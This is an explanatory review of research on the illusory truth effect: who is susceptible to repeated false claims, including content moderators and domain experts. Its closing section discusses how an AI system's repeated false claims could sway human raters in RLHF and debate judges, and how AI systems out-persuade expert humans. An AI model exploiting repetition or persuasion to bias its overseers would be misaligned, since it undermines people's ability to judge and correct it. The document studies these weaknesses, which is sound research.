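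A more direct test would ask specialists and laypeople to judge the same plausible falsehoods from the specialists' field. Suppose the specialists could retrieve 90 percent of the answers and the laypeople none, with the other values as in the earlier illustration. Under either model, repetition would raise the laypeople's acceptance by 9 points. For the specialists, the knowledge-first model predicts a rise of about 1 point and the fluency-first model about 17, so the models differ on which group repetition should affect more. The specialists would also need to judge some claims to which they didn't know the answer. Training might make them less inclined to trust familiarity in general, and without those claims, a small effect on the known falsehoods could be due to that caution even if they consulted their knowledge second.

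## Do intelligent and analytic people show a smaller effect?

Intelligent people, or people who habitually question their first impressions, might distrust familiarity in general without professional training. That distrust could protect them even from claims they know nothing about.

But intelligence might also make repetition more effective. Repetition can only influence readers who took in the claim the first time and kept some trace of it in memory, and intelligent people tend to be better at both. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* (Zajdler and Schnuerch, 2026) describes an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which the effect was larger after people wrote about how the statements related to themselves than after they only noted where each statement appeared. *Investigating the robustness of the illusory truth effect across individual differences* (De keersmaecker,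 Dunning and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which people with Alzheimer's disease showed a smaller effect than healthy people of the same age. De keersmaecker and colleagues suggest that greater ability could make a repeated claim easier to process while making people less inclined to treat that ease as a sign of truth. The two influences might cancel out.

### Seven studies of ability and thinking style

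De keersmaecker and colleagues ran six studies with trivia, such as the false claim that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, and reanalysed a seventh in which Pennycook and colleagues had used political headlines. The studies included 2,196 people in total. In the table, effects in percentage points come from true-or-false answers.

| Study | People | Repeated and new items | Measures | Repetition effect |
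|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 students | 10 of each | Fluid intelligence, need for closure, self-reported style | 22 points |
| 2 | 200 online | 10 of each | Verbal intelligence | 10 points |
| 3 | 300 online | 60 of each | Self-reported style | 0.26 on a 7-point scale |
| 4 | 231 online | 30 of each | Self-reported style | 12 points |
| 5 | 199 online | 10 of each | Verbal intelligence, Cognitive Reflection Test | 16 points |
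| 6 | 336 online | 10 of each | Self-reported style, Cognitive Reflection Test | 22 points |
| 7 | 723 online | 8 of each (headlines) | Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.09 on a 4-point scale |

The researchers measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, by giving students 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 problems as they could. They measured verbal intelligence by having participants match 50 words to four pictures. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer, so a high score requires both the inclination and the ability to think again. Participants also completed questionnaires about how much they relied on intuition, how much they enjoyed reasoning, and their need for cognitive closure, meaning a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity.

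None of these measures predicted the size of the repetition effect when the researchers pooled the studies that used it. For intelligence, the data were 21 times as probable under the hypothesis of no relationship as under the researchers' alternative hypothesis, which allowed for a relationship in either direction. The ratio was 10.5 for need for closure and 7.8 for the Cognitive Reflection Test. But the alternative hypothesis gave considerable weight to strong relationships, so these ratios are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

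Three of the 19 separate correlations were statistically significant. In Study 1, students who said they relied on intuition showed a larger effect, but this did not appear in the three other studies that used the same questionnaire. People who described themselves as rational thinkers showed a larger effect in Study 3 but a smaller one in Study 4, even though those two studies collected the most judgments from each person and so should have been the best at detecting a real relationship.

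### People who like to think

Other researchers have found that thinking style matters, but only under some conditions. Stump and colleagues (2022) compared delays of ten minutes and one week between exposure and test. Later summaries of their results differ. According to Zajdler and Schnuerch, preference for deliberation and need for closure were both related to the size of the effect, more strongly after ten minutes than after a week. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, describe the results for deliberation as null or inconsistent. They report a relationship only for need for closure, and only after the short delay, when people who wanted firm answers showed a larger effect.

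The result for need for closure doesn't necessarily conflict with the null result from De keersmaecker and colleagues. They measured need for closure only in Study 1, where participants judged the statements five to seven days after reading them. Stump and colleagues also found no relationship after a similar delay.

Psychologists have also studied need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Arkes and colleagues (1991) and Boehm (1994) tested whether people with a high need for cognition show a larger illusory truth effect, and found no evidence that they do. In *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* (2020), Newman, Jalbert and colleagues found some evidence of a larger effect across several experiments, but only when they had not warned participants that some claims might be false. Calio and colleagues point out that the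 relationship was significant in one experiment and only slight in another.

If this relationship is real, enjoying thought makes people more susceptible to repetition. People who like thinking may process a statement more deeply when they first read it, which would strengthen the memory that the repetition effect depends on. A warning might lead them to put the same effort into doubting the statement. Scepticism may help more than a love of thinking, since Calio and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by DiFonzo and colleagues in which repetition influenced sceptical people slightly less. But that is a single small effect, and few such findings have replicated.

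### Paying people to be accurate

Intelligent and analytic people might be able to resist repetition but not bother to do so for a trivia question. Researchers including Speckmann and Unkelbach have tried giving people a reason to make the effort by paying them for correct answers. Ye and colleagues write that the illusory truth effect persists when participants have an incentive to be accurate.

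With obscure trivia, we would expect this even from people trying their hardest. Someone who has no idea whether Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon can't work it out for a bonus, and the feeling of having heard it somewhere may be their best evidence. Payment is a better test when people know the answer. Schmidt and Heck paid participants for correct answers in two of their experiments, and repetition still made participants more likely to accept falsehoods that most people could have identified.

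Motivation may reduce the effect only when people also have the mental capacity to think carefully. Zajdler and Schnuerch describe an experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues in which the effect was smaller among people who had both capacity and motivation when they judged the statements than among those who lacked one or both. This suggests that careful thought can sometimes reduce the effect, even if people who generally think carefully don't show a smaller effect in an ordinary experiment.

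### Why a null result can mislead

An experiment can show clearly that repetition raises belief on average but still be poor at showing whose belief it raises most. Suppose someone calls seven of ten repeated statements true and five of ten new ones. Her repetition effect is 20 percentage points, but changing a single answer would shift it by 10. Chance variation in answers mostly cancels out in an average over hundreds of people, but it remains in each person's score, so a real relationship between the effect and intelligence will look weaker than it is.

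How much weaker it looks depends on the experiment's reliability. Zajdler and Schnuerch write σ_B for the true spread of the repetition effect between people and σ_W for the random variation in one person's answers. Averaging L answers divides the random variance by L. The repetition effect is the difference between two such averages, one for repeated statements and one for new ones, so it contains twice that amount. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences between people:

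$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + 2\sigma_W^2/L} = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + 2/L}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_W}$$

The ratio γ compares true differences with noise. It depends on the materials, the procedure and the participants, but not on the number of statements.

Zajdler and Schnuerch estimated γ for 32 studies and found values from 0.03 to 0.81, with a median of 0.41. The median expected reliability was 0.62, which is low for comparing individuals. As an illustration, suppose that the true correlation between ability and the repetition effect is −0.30, so that more able people are less susceptible, and that the ability test has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

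| γ | Statements per condition | Reliability of the effect | Correlation a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 0.46 | −0.18 |
| 0.41 | 20 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| 0.41 | 48 | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 0.10 | 48 | 0.19 | −0.12 |

A reliability of 0.80 requires about 48 repeated and 48 new statements if γ is 0.41, and about 800 of each if γ is 0.10. Recruiting more participants doesn't make up for having too few statements, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the weakened correlation, which could be much smaller than the true one.

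The three studies of intelligence by De keersmaecker and colleagues used only ten statements of each kind. Zajdler and Schnuerch didn't analyse them, because their method excludes true-or-false answers, but the published averages allow a rough estimate of reliability. If repetition had affected everyone equally, chance would have given the individual effects a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 28 or 29 points, so the reliability, or the share of variance due to true differences, was roughly 0.40 to 0.47. A true correlation of −0.30 would then have appeared as about −0.18. That could have gone undetected in one study of 200 people, but probably not in all three together.

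### When people differ least

Reliability also falls as the delay between reading and judging grows. Zajdler and Schnuerch estimate that γ in Henderson and colleagues' experiment was 0.54 immediately after exposure, 0.30 after a day, 0.08 after a week and 0.04 after a month. With 16 repeated and 16 new statements, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.70, 0.42, 0.05 and 0.01.

This suggests a different reading of the results from Stump and colleagues. If the true correlation with a trait stayed at −0.30, a researcher using Henderson's design would see about −0.22 immediately and −0.06 a week later. A trait could therefore seem to stop mattering only because the experiment could no longer detect its influence. A trait also has less to influence after a week, because the true differences between people have nearly disappeared along with most of the effect.

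Zajdler and Schnuerch explain this link between the average effect and individual differences by assuming that repetition makes claims seem truer to some people and makes no difference to others, but never makes claims seem less true. If nobody's true effect is below zero, a small average means almost everyone's effect is close to zero. Across their studies, γ was strongly correlated with the average effect (r = 0.76).

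What people do when they first read a statement also makes a large difference. In one of Zajdler's experiments, some participants sorted statements by topic at the first reading, and others judged whether they were true. The true spread between people in susceptibility to repetition was 0.29 in the sorting group and 0.02 in the judging group, on ratings that run from −1 to 1. The random variation was almost the same in both. Judging truth at the first reading therefore left almost no differences between people for intelligence or thinking style to explain. This is some of the best evidence that how a person first reads a claim matters more than traits like these.

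Knowledge seems to have a similar effect. The median true spread was 0.32 in studies with unknown trivia but only 0.02 or 0.03 in studies with statements that participants knew or probably knew. Zajdler and Schnuerch therefore recommend unknown trivia for studying individual differences. But using only unknown trivia excludes one of the main ways intelligence might help, by making people better at recalling and applying what they know.

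Zajdler and Schnuerch acknowledge that these comparisons mostly come from separate studies that differed in several ways at once. They also couldn't include the studies that had looked for links with personality or ability. Their explanation for the conflicting findings in those studies is plausible, but they haven't shown that the studies that found no link were less reliable than those that did.

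### Whether the same people are susceptible every time

Intelligence is fairly stable in adults, so it can't explain much of a person's susceptibility if that susceptibility changes from week to week. Calio and colleagues tested 166 people twice, about a week apart, with different trivia each time. In each session, participants sorted 20 statements by topic, did another task for ten minutes, and then rated those statements and 20 new ones. Repetition raised the average rating by nearly 0.2 of a point on a six-point scale in both sessions. But the size of a person's effect in the first session was almost uncorrelated with its size in the second (r = 0.04, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.19).

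They also split each person's answers from a single session into two halves and correlated the effect in one half with the effect in the other. The correlations, which they calculated separately for four combinations of statements, ranged from −0.15 to 0.11. Since the experiment couldn't measure a person's susceptibility consistently within one session, the low correlation between sessions doesn't show that susceptibility changes over time.

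In a second experiment, 116 students rated some of the same statements a week apart, and the correlation between two such measurements was 0.12. These students had judged the statements' truth at the first reading, and people differ least after that task.

Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect that 20 statements per condition were too few to give a reliable result. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. With the median γ of 0.41 and a perfectly stable trait, 20 statements should have produced a correlation of about 0.63 between the two sessions, but the top of the interval was only 0.19. For a correlation that low, γ would have to be below about 0.15. Yet the first experiment used obscure trivia, a topic-sorting task, a short delay and an online sample of adults, much as Zajdler and Schnuerch recommend, so their recommendations evidently don't guarantee a reliable measure.

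*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result, based on far more answers. The researchers tested 113 people in Belgium and 430 in the United Kingdom in five sessions over 33 days, collecting 200 truth judgments per person and 108,600 in total. People differed substantially and consistently in how much repetition affected them. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the effect was small or close to zero for many participants and large for relatively few.

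They found no evidence that repetition consistently lowered anyone's belief. In *The truth revisited* (2020), Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder had concluded from eight data sets that a minority of people reliably judge repeated statements as less true. Schnuerch's more recent work with Zajdler instead assumes that people show a positive effect or none. The newer conclusion is more convincing because it rests on repeated measurements of the same people, which make it easier to rule out reversals that occur by chance.

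Some people do seem to be resistant to repetition, but averaging across people obscures this. Researchers still mostly don't know what distinguishes them. De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues report that a measure called Preference for Fluency modestly predicted who was more susceptible. This suggests that the difference may lie partly in how people respond to information that feels easy to process, rather than in how well they reason.

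### How large a benefit is still possible

Low reliability weakens a correlation but does not shrink the average difference between more and less intelligent people. If the most intelligent participants had a true effect five points smaller than everyone else's, random errors would make individual scores less accurate but leave the average gap at about five points. We can therefore estimate the largest benefit of intelligence consistent with the data without knowing exactly how reliable the experiments were.

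The three studies of intelligence by De keersmaecker and colleagues included 606 people. With the researchers' settings, odds of 21 to 1 in favour of no relationship are about the strongest a sample of that size could produce, so the pooled correlation must have been very close to zero. Its margin of error is about 0.08 in either direction. The individual effects have a standard deviation of about 29 points, and 0.08 times 29 is 2.3. As a rough limit, someone one standard deviation above average in measured ability might therefore have an effect 2.3 points smaller than average, and someone two standard deviations above might have one about 5 points smaller.

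The average effect in these three studies was 16 points, so a person in roughly the top 2 percent for ability might have an effect of 11 points. The data are equally compatible with an effect of 21 points for such a person. Allowing for errors in the ability tests would make the possible benefit slightly larger. So would adjusting for the range of intelligence in the sample, because a third of the participants were psychology students, who probably vary less in intelligence than the general population.

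That limit applies to trivia that hardly anyone could verify from memory. Only the headlines in Study 7 gave participants much to reason about, and people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not show a detectably smaller effect there either. But each person saw only eight repeated headlines, and the average effect was only 0.09 of a point, so a difference would have been hard to detect even if the most reflective participants had shown no effect at all.

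## Do specialists resist repeated claims in their own work?

People who judge claims for a living might have some protection that tests of intelligence and thinking style don't measure. Auditors spend years checking whether statements are correct, and doctors also know the subject of the medical claims they judge. Most experiments on ability and thinking style tested students or online volunteers, who had little reason to care whether trivia was true.

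The closest test of working professionals involves content moderators, who review posts for technology companies and decide which ones to remove. Their job repeatedly exposes them to the same false claims. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin and colleagues cite a report in The Verge about former moderators who said that the posts they reviewed had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust or doubt that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. These accounts can't show that repetition was responsible, because the posts presumably contained arguments as well as claims.

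Moderators' work might also protect them from the illusory truth effect. Lin and colleagues reasoned that people who regularly decide whether content breaks a rule may pay attention to accuracy even when no one asks them to.

### Moderators during a shift

The moderators worked for TaskUs, a company that moderates content for major technology firms. Most were in India or the Philippines. All moderated content in English and had been with the company for at least three months. In the first experiment, 239 started the task during a work shift and 199 finished it.

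Lin and colleagues used 48 headlines about COVID-19, 24 false ones from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and 24 true ones from mainstream news sources. Each moderator rated how interesting 16 of the headlines were, filled in questionnaires, and then rated the accuracy of all 48 from 1 ("definitely inaccurate") to 6 ("definitely accurate").

Moderators rated repeated headlines 0.10 points higher than new ones (95% interval 0.04 to 0.15). The effect did not clearly differ between false headlines (about 0.115 points in the fitted model) and true ones (about 0.085).

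The abstract describes the result as a 7.1 percent increase in belief after exposure to false claims, but this is a relative increase and covers true and false headlines together. If any rating above the middle of the scale counts as "true", moderators accepted 45.3 percent of new headlines and 48.5 percent of repeated ones. The difference of 3.2 percentage points is 7.1 percent of 45.3, so repetition led moderators to accept about three more headlines in every hundred.

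Moderators who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded, analytic thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but this doesn't indicate that repetition affected them less. Lin and colleagues do not report a smaller effect of repetition for these moderators or for those with more job experience.

### Are moderators less susceptible than the public?

Before testing moderators again, the researchers ran a similar experiment on 997 members of the public in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. This also helped fill a gap in research on the illusory truth effect, almost all of which comes from Western countries. Only one of the 99 articles that Ye and colleagues analysed reported research from Asia.

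Some participants, chosen at random, rated the first 16 headlines for interest, and the others rated them for accuracy. The researchers then repeated this version with 239 moderators who had not taken part before. The table shows the results for people who first rated interest, in points on the six-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group | People | True minus false headlines | Repetition effect, all headlines | Repetition effect, false headlines |
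|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators, first experiment | 199 | 0.66 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | about 0.115 (implied) |
| Public, India | 512 | 0.28 | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.17) |
| Public, Philippines | 610 | 0.42 | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| Moderators, second experiment | 134 | 0.40 | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.12) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.18) |

The first group of moderators separated true headlines from false ones better than either public sample did, but the second group did no better than the public in the Philippines. The experiments may have used different headlines, since the researchers chose ones that were current at the time. So it isn't clear that moderators are more accurate than other people, at least about COVID-19.

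A rough calculation from the published intervals, weighted toward the more precise estimates, gives an average repetition effect across all headlines of 0.08 for moderators and 0.10 for the public. The difference of 0.02 has a 95% interval of about −0.03 to 0.07. The data are therefore consistent with moderators being as susceptible as the public, but also with repetition affecting them only about a third as much.

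Moderators may also have seen some of the "new" headlines before, because the false ones were already circulating and moderators were likely to come across them at work. If so, the experiment partly compared claims they had seen once with claims they had seen twice. The first exposure increases belief the most, so earlier exposure at work could have hidden much of the effect. The public had also read a lot about COVID-19, but had probably seen fewer of the false claims.

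The participants were also experts in moderation rather than medicine. A virologist might have recognised many of the false headlines immediately. The researchers did not test what each participant knew about each claim, so we can't tell from the results how repetition affects moderators when they already know whether a claim is true.

### Asking moderators to judge accuracy

Members of the public who had first judged the headlines' accuracy rated repeated false headlines slightly lower than new ones. The difference was −0.03 of a point in India (95% interval −0.08 to 0.01) and −0.05 in the Philippines (−0.09 to −0.01). Compared with rating interest, judging accuracy reduced the repetition effect for false headlines by 0.14 of a point in India and 0.16 in the Philippines.

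The reduction among moderators was 0.15, almost the same, although the smaller sample makes this estimate less certain (0.02 to 0.28). This is evidence against the idea that moderators judge accuracy by default. If they were already judging accuracy while rating interest, asking them to do it should have made little difference.

This result is weaker evidence about what happens at work, where moderators don't rate how interesting posts are. Being told to rate interest may have stopped them from using a habit they rely on when moderating. A better test would have a third group decide whether each headline breaks a platform's rules, as they do at work, and then measure the repetition effect. If the effect were as small as it was after accuracy ratings, the job itself would seem to protect them.

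A content moderator may be able to tell that a post is hateful or graphic without considering whether it is true. Lin and colleagues also mention reports that moderators don't always make decisions primarily with accuracy in mind.

Dropout may also have biased the second experiment with moderators. Of the 289 people who started, 50 dropped out, and the survey platform did not record which task they had been given. Among those who finished, 134 had rated interest and 105 had rated accuracy. If people were equally likely to be given either task and equally likely to finish either one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. The imbalance could be chance, or more people may have quit the accuracy task, leaving a more careful group.

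Moderators in the accuracy group scored higher on the questionnaire about open-minded thinking. The researchers think, plausibly, that the task itself changed their answers, because the moderators filled in the questionnaire afterwards and the same difference appeared in India, where there was no sign of uneven dropout. The protective effect also remained when the researchers adjusted for questionnaire scores and other characteristics, with estimates of 0.13 and 0.19 from two methods.

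Lin and colleagues suggest that companies could occasionally ask moderators to judge the accuracy of the content they review. In their experiments, participants in the accuracy groups judged every headline in the exposure phase, so the results don't show whether occasional prompts would work. Participants also rated the headlines again in the same session, so it is unknown whether the protection would last until a moderator's next shift. Earlier experiments suggest that it may fade within days for claims that people can't identify as false from their own knowledge.

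The more educated Indian participants benefited more from judging accuracy. This would fit the finding by Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh that judging accuracy helps most when people have relevant knowledge to retrieve. But this analysis of the Indian participants was unplanned, and no individual difference in the study consistently changed how much judging accuracy helped.

### Who carried out the research

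Four of the moderator study's eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google. TaskUs also helped design the two experiments with moderators and recruited the participants. *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators*, on the TaskUs website, presents the paper as a publication by the company's own research division.

A company that sells moderation has an interest in showing that a cheap remedy works, but less interest in finding that its staff are susceptible. The researchers preregistered their main analyses and published their data and code, which makes the results harder to bias and easier for others to check.

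TaskUs goes further than the evidence when it writes that an accuracy mindset can improve moderators' "factual discernment and decision-making ability". In the experiment, that mindset reduced the gap between how true repeated and new falsehoods seemed, but the researchers did not measure any moderation decisions. Calvillo and Smelter's results with headlines suggest that this gap can shrink without people becoming better at telling true claims from false ones.

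### Moderators are not fact-checkers

Everyone in Lin and colleagues' professional sample was a content moderator, but some later readers have taken the moderators for fact-checkers. Zajdler and Schnuerch, for example, cite Lin and colleagues when they write that "not even professional fact checkers are immune" to the effect. The mistake is understandable, because one heading in the original paper is a question about whether "professional fact-checkers" judge repeated content as more accurate. But Lin and colleagues list fact-checkers as a group for future research.

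The difference matters because fact-checkers try to find out whether claims are true, usually by looking for evidence. Their work therefore involves the same thing that protected participants in the accuracy groups, and they also learn the answer. Repetition may therefore do little to make the claims they have checked seem truer, but it could still affect claims they merely scroll past while deciding what to check. No published experiment seems to have tested either prediction.

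### People who know the field

Moderators have a relevant role but may not have relevant knowledge. Studies of domain expertise instead test whether people who know more about a subject are less affected by repeated claims about it. Fazio and colleagues noted in 2015 that earlier studies had conflicting results.

Sonnenschein (2022) describes conflicting findings in *The Role of Knowledge and Overconfidence*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam. According to the thesis, Srull (1983) found a smaller illusory truth effect among people highly familiar with a field, while Boehm (1994) and Arkes, Hackett and Boehm (1989), in *The generality of the relation between familiarity and judged validity*, found a larger one.

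Sonnenschein suggests several explanations. The effect might really differ between fields, or researchers might have measured familiarity in different ways. Broad categories of familiarity could also mix people who know a field well with people who only think they do. If overconfident beginners are especially susceptible, a study that counts them as "familiar" could find that familiarity increases the effect, even if real knowledge reduces it.

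To test this, he ran an online experiment with statements about economics and medicine. Participants saw some of the statements, took a short quiz in both fields, and then rated the truth of old and new statements. They also reported how confident they were in their quiz answers, so he could compare their confidence with their scores.

He reports that repetition seemed to have a stronger effect on people with a little familiarity and a weaker one on people with more, and that overconfidence seemed to increase the effect. If this is right, an introductory course might make someone more susceptible to false claims about medicine, while a medical degree might make them less so. Public information campaigns might also make people more susceptible, since they usually give people a little knowledge.

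The thesis has not been peer reviewed, and its design leaves other explanations open. Scoring well on a short quiz requires far less expertise than being an economist or a doctor. Participants also took the quiz between the two readings, so it may have reminded the better-informed ones of what they knew just before they rated the statements.

The thesis also compares people by their score for a whole field, so a smaller average effect among the better informed could come entirely from statements they could identify as true or false. It is therefore still unclear whether expertise helps with claims that an expert can't settle, and some psychologists would expect it to do harm there.

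### When related knowledge could make repetition more convincing

In *The illusory certainty*, Stump, Voss and Rummel contrast the false claim about the California condor, which fits what many people know about condors, with the claim that the California sparrow hawk is the world's largest bird of prey. That claim also names a place, a bird and a size, but the parts don't fit together because people don't associate sparrows or hawks with great size.

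The contrast suggests one reason studies of expertise might disagree. A birdwatcher who doesn't know the right answer should find the condor claim more believable than a novice does, and the sparrow hawk claim less believable. Related knowledge could therefore seem to hurt or help, depending on which kind of falsehood researchers choose.

But related knowledge can make a false claim more believable while reducing the effect of repeating it. In the simulation by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, a repetition boost of 0.1 raises an undecided novice's chance of answering "true" by 7.9 percentage points, from 50 to 57.9 percent. If related knowledge raises the claim's plausibility to 1.0 for the birdwatcher, the same boost adds only 4.4 points, from 84.1 to 88.5 percent.

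Repetition could still affect experts more than novices if experts remember the first reading better, since novices may remember almost nothing of a sentence full of technical terms. But experts already read such sentences easily, so repetition may do less to make them easier to read.

Confidence is a separate danger, and the evidence for it is stronger. Stump, Voss and Rummel analysed 29,490 truth judgments by 247 people from two earlier data sets and a new experiment. Participants first sorted statements by topic. Ten minutes later, they judged 30 repeated and 30 new statements as true or false, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("very uncertain") to 6 ("very certain"). They did the same a week later with other statements.

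| Data set | People | Confidence about new statements, after ten minutes | Rise with repetition, after ten minutes | Rise with repetition, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 3.03 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| B | 75 | 2.88 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| C | 75 | 2.66 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Repetition made people more confident in their answers, even when they judged a statement false. After ten minutes, confidence rose by 0.67 to 0.89 of a point when people answered "true" and by 0.23 to 0.41 when they answered "false". Whether the statements were actually true made no consistent difference.

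Added confidence could matter more for experts than a small change in belief. A cardiologist who feels unsure about a figure from an unfamiliar trial can look it up. If repetition makes her more certain of a wrong figure, she may not check it and so miss the mistake. The experiments did not test whether confident participants were less willing to check, but Stump, Voss and Rummel study confidence partly because it affects whether people look for more information.

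They argue that related knowledge should raise confidence as repetition does, by making a statement easier to process. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not measure how much anyone knew about the topics and instead treated a "true" answer as a sign that a statement fitted with what the person already knew. In two of the three data sets, people were more confident about new statements they called true than about those they called false, by 0.26 and 0.29 of a point. In the third, the difference was 0.04 and not significant.

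However, people could be more confident in "true" answers for other reasons. For example, they might hesitate to call a statement false if they cannot name the correct answer. To show that partial expertise produces false certainty, researchers would need to compare people who know different amounts about a field, using claims that none of them can confirm or rule out.

### What other professions might have in common with moderators

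The moderator experiments can't replace tests of doctors, jurors or intelligence analysts, whose work differs in the ways that seem to matter most. One difference is whether they judge a claim when they first encounter it. An auditor who checks a company's statement against its records judges it immediately and finds out whether it is correct, but a doctor who reads a journal to learn about new treatments may not. A juror may hear the same allegation several times over days, while instructed not to reach a verdict until all the evidence is in. If judging a claim early is what protects people, those instructions could unintentionally make jurors more susceptible to repetition, although deciding too early would cause other problems.

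For intelligence analysts and journalists, repetition can be evidence. An event is more likely to have happened if two independent sources report it. If both reports rely on the same source, the second adds no evidence, but it will still feel more familiar than the first. Professional training can teach people to trace where a claim came from, which addresses the error of counting one source as two. The training may not remove the feeling of familiarity, which would still be there when they had no time to check the source.

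## What the findings imply for people who judge persuasive AI

People who rate AI systems' answers can also mistake one source for several. A language model that picked up a false claim in training may repeat it in dozens of answers to different questions. A rater who reads them all will find the claim very familiar, although it has only one source.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare an AI system's answers, and the developer trains the system to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. If repetition makes a false claim seem truer to these raters, they may score answers containing it higher, and the system may learn to make the claim more often. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin and colleagues similarly worry that moderators who come to believe false claims could supply worse training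 data for the software that flags harmful posts.

Human feedback is less useful when an AI system has more knowledge than the person rating it. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. But debaters tend to restate their main claims, so a judge may read the same claim several times within a few minutes.

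### How these jobs differ from the laboratory

A debate judge has some protection that participants in the standard experiment lack. She tries from the start to decide which side is right, and people who judge whether a statement is true when they first read it later show a much smaller repetition effect. Both sides also repeat themselves. If repetition makes each answer seem truer by the same amount, the effects cancel out when she compares the answers.

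The boosts may not be equal, though. A debater who spends a turn rebutting an invented statistic has less room to restate his own case, and may have to repeat the statistic to rebut it. Debate is also meant for questions that the judge can't answer herself, so she will often lack the knowledge to resist a false claim.

Raters are probably more exposed to the effect. Their instructions may ask which answer is more helpful or better written, which is closer to rating how interesting a claim is than to judging whether it is true. Even a rater who checks the main point of an answer may not check a background claim, and may then see it again the next day. The effect of one reading fades over a month, but each new answer that repeats the claim can renew it, and raters have no opponent to object to it. However, a rater with enough time can look the claim up.

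Henderson and colleagues found an average repetition effect of 0.38 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which equals about 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a person's individual judgments vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.53 on the second scale, repetition shifts each judgment by about 0.24 standard deviations (0.13 / 0.53). The last column of the table assumes that judging truth first shrinks this shift by the same proportion as in Ye and colleagues, where the average effect was 0.10 instead of 0.42.

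| Chance of accepting the claim when new | Repeated, after ordinary reading | Repeated, after judging truth first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 52% |
| 5% | 8% | 6% |

A shift from 50 to 59 percent could matter a lot in training because developers can average out random errors across many ratings, but not a bias that pushes most raters in the same direction. But these figures come from obscure trivia, and nobody has measured the shift among people rating AI systems.

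### Experiments with judges of AI debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested whether debate helps people who start with a mistaken belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

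Participants recruited online chose which of two statements they believed and rated their confidence. They then read a debate in which two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again. Other participants took part in a "consultancy", in which a single AI system argued for one answer, right or wrong, and the participant could question it.

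Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028), while consultancy produced no clear change (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain than these figures suggest, because the debate judges started well below chance. Debate judges finished about 9 points more accurate than consultancy judges, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to 24, assuming the 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges that the percentages approximately imply.

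Carro and colleagues varied the format and the judges' prior beliefs, but not how often the debaters repeated a claim. Consultancy, in which only one side repeats itself, made judges more confident but not more accurate. Repetition can have this effect, but so could a fluent argument that nobody answers.

Another group of judges answered a final question about a related statement that their debate had not covered. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question the AI systems had debated. Familiar wording can't easily explain accuracy on a statement the debate didn't contain. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to 13 points, so this is weak evidence that familiarity played no part.

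According to Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. Later researchers varied the debaters' skill, the judges' beliefs and whether debaters could choose their side. None of these earlier experiments seems to have varied repetition while keeping the arguments the same.

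*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that expert debate coaches preferred the AI system's arguments, evidence and cases. But a coach can admire a well-built case without believing its claims, and knowing how to argue about energy policy is different from knowing about energy.

### Experts who persuade and experts who are persuaded

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with highly skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The debaters had helped choose the proposals and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The AI systems still shifted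 opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The gap was 4.1 points after the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

The experts in this research were trying to persuade members of the public, so the findings don't show that experts can't resist persuasive AI. An expert who is less able than an AI system to change strangers' minds might still be very hard for it to persuade.

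Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people being persuaded how much they knew about each issue. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 points among more knowledgeable ones. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge reduced the effect of AI itself. Even if they did, general knowledge of a political issue is very different from professional expertise.

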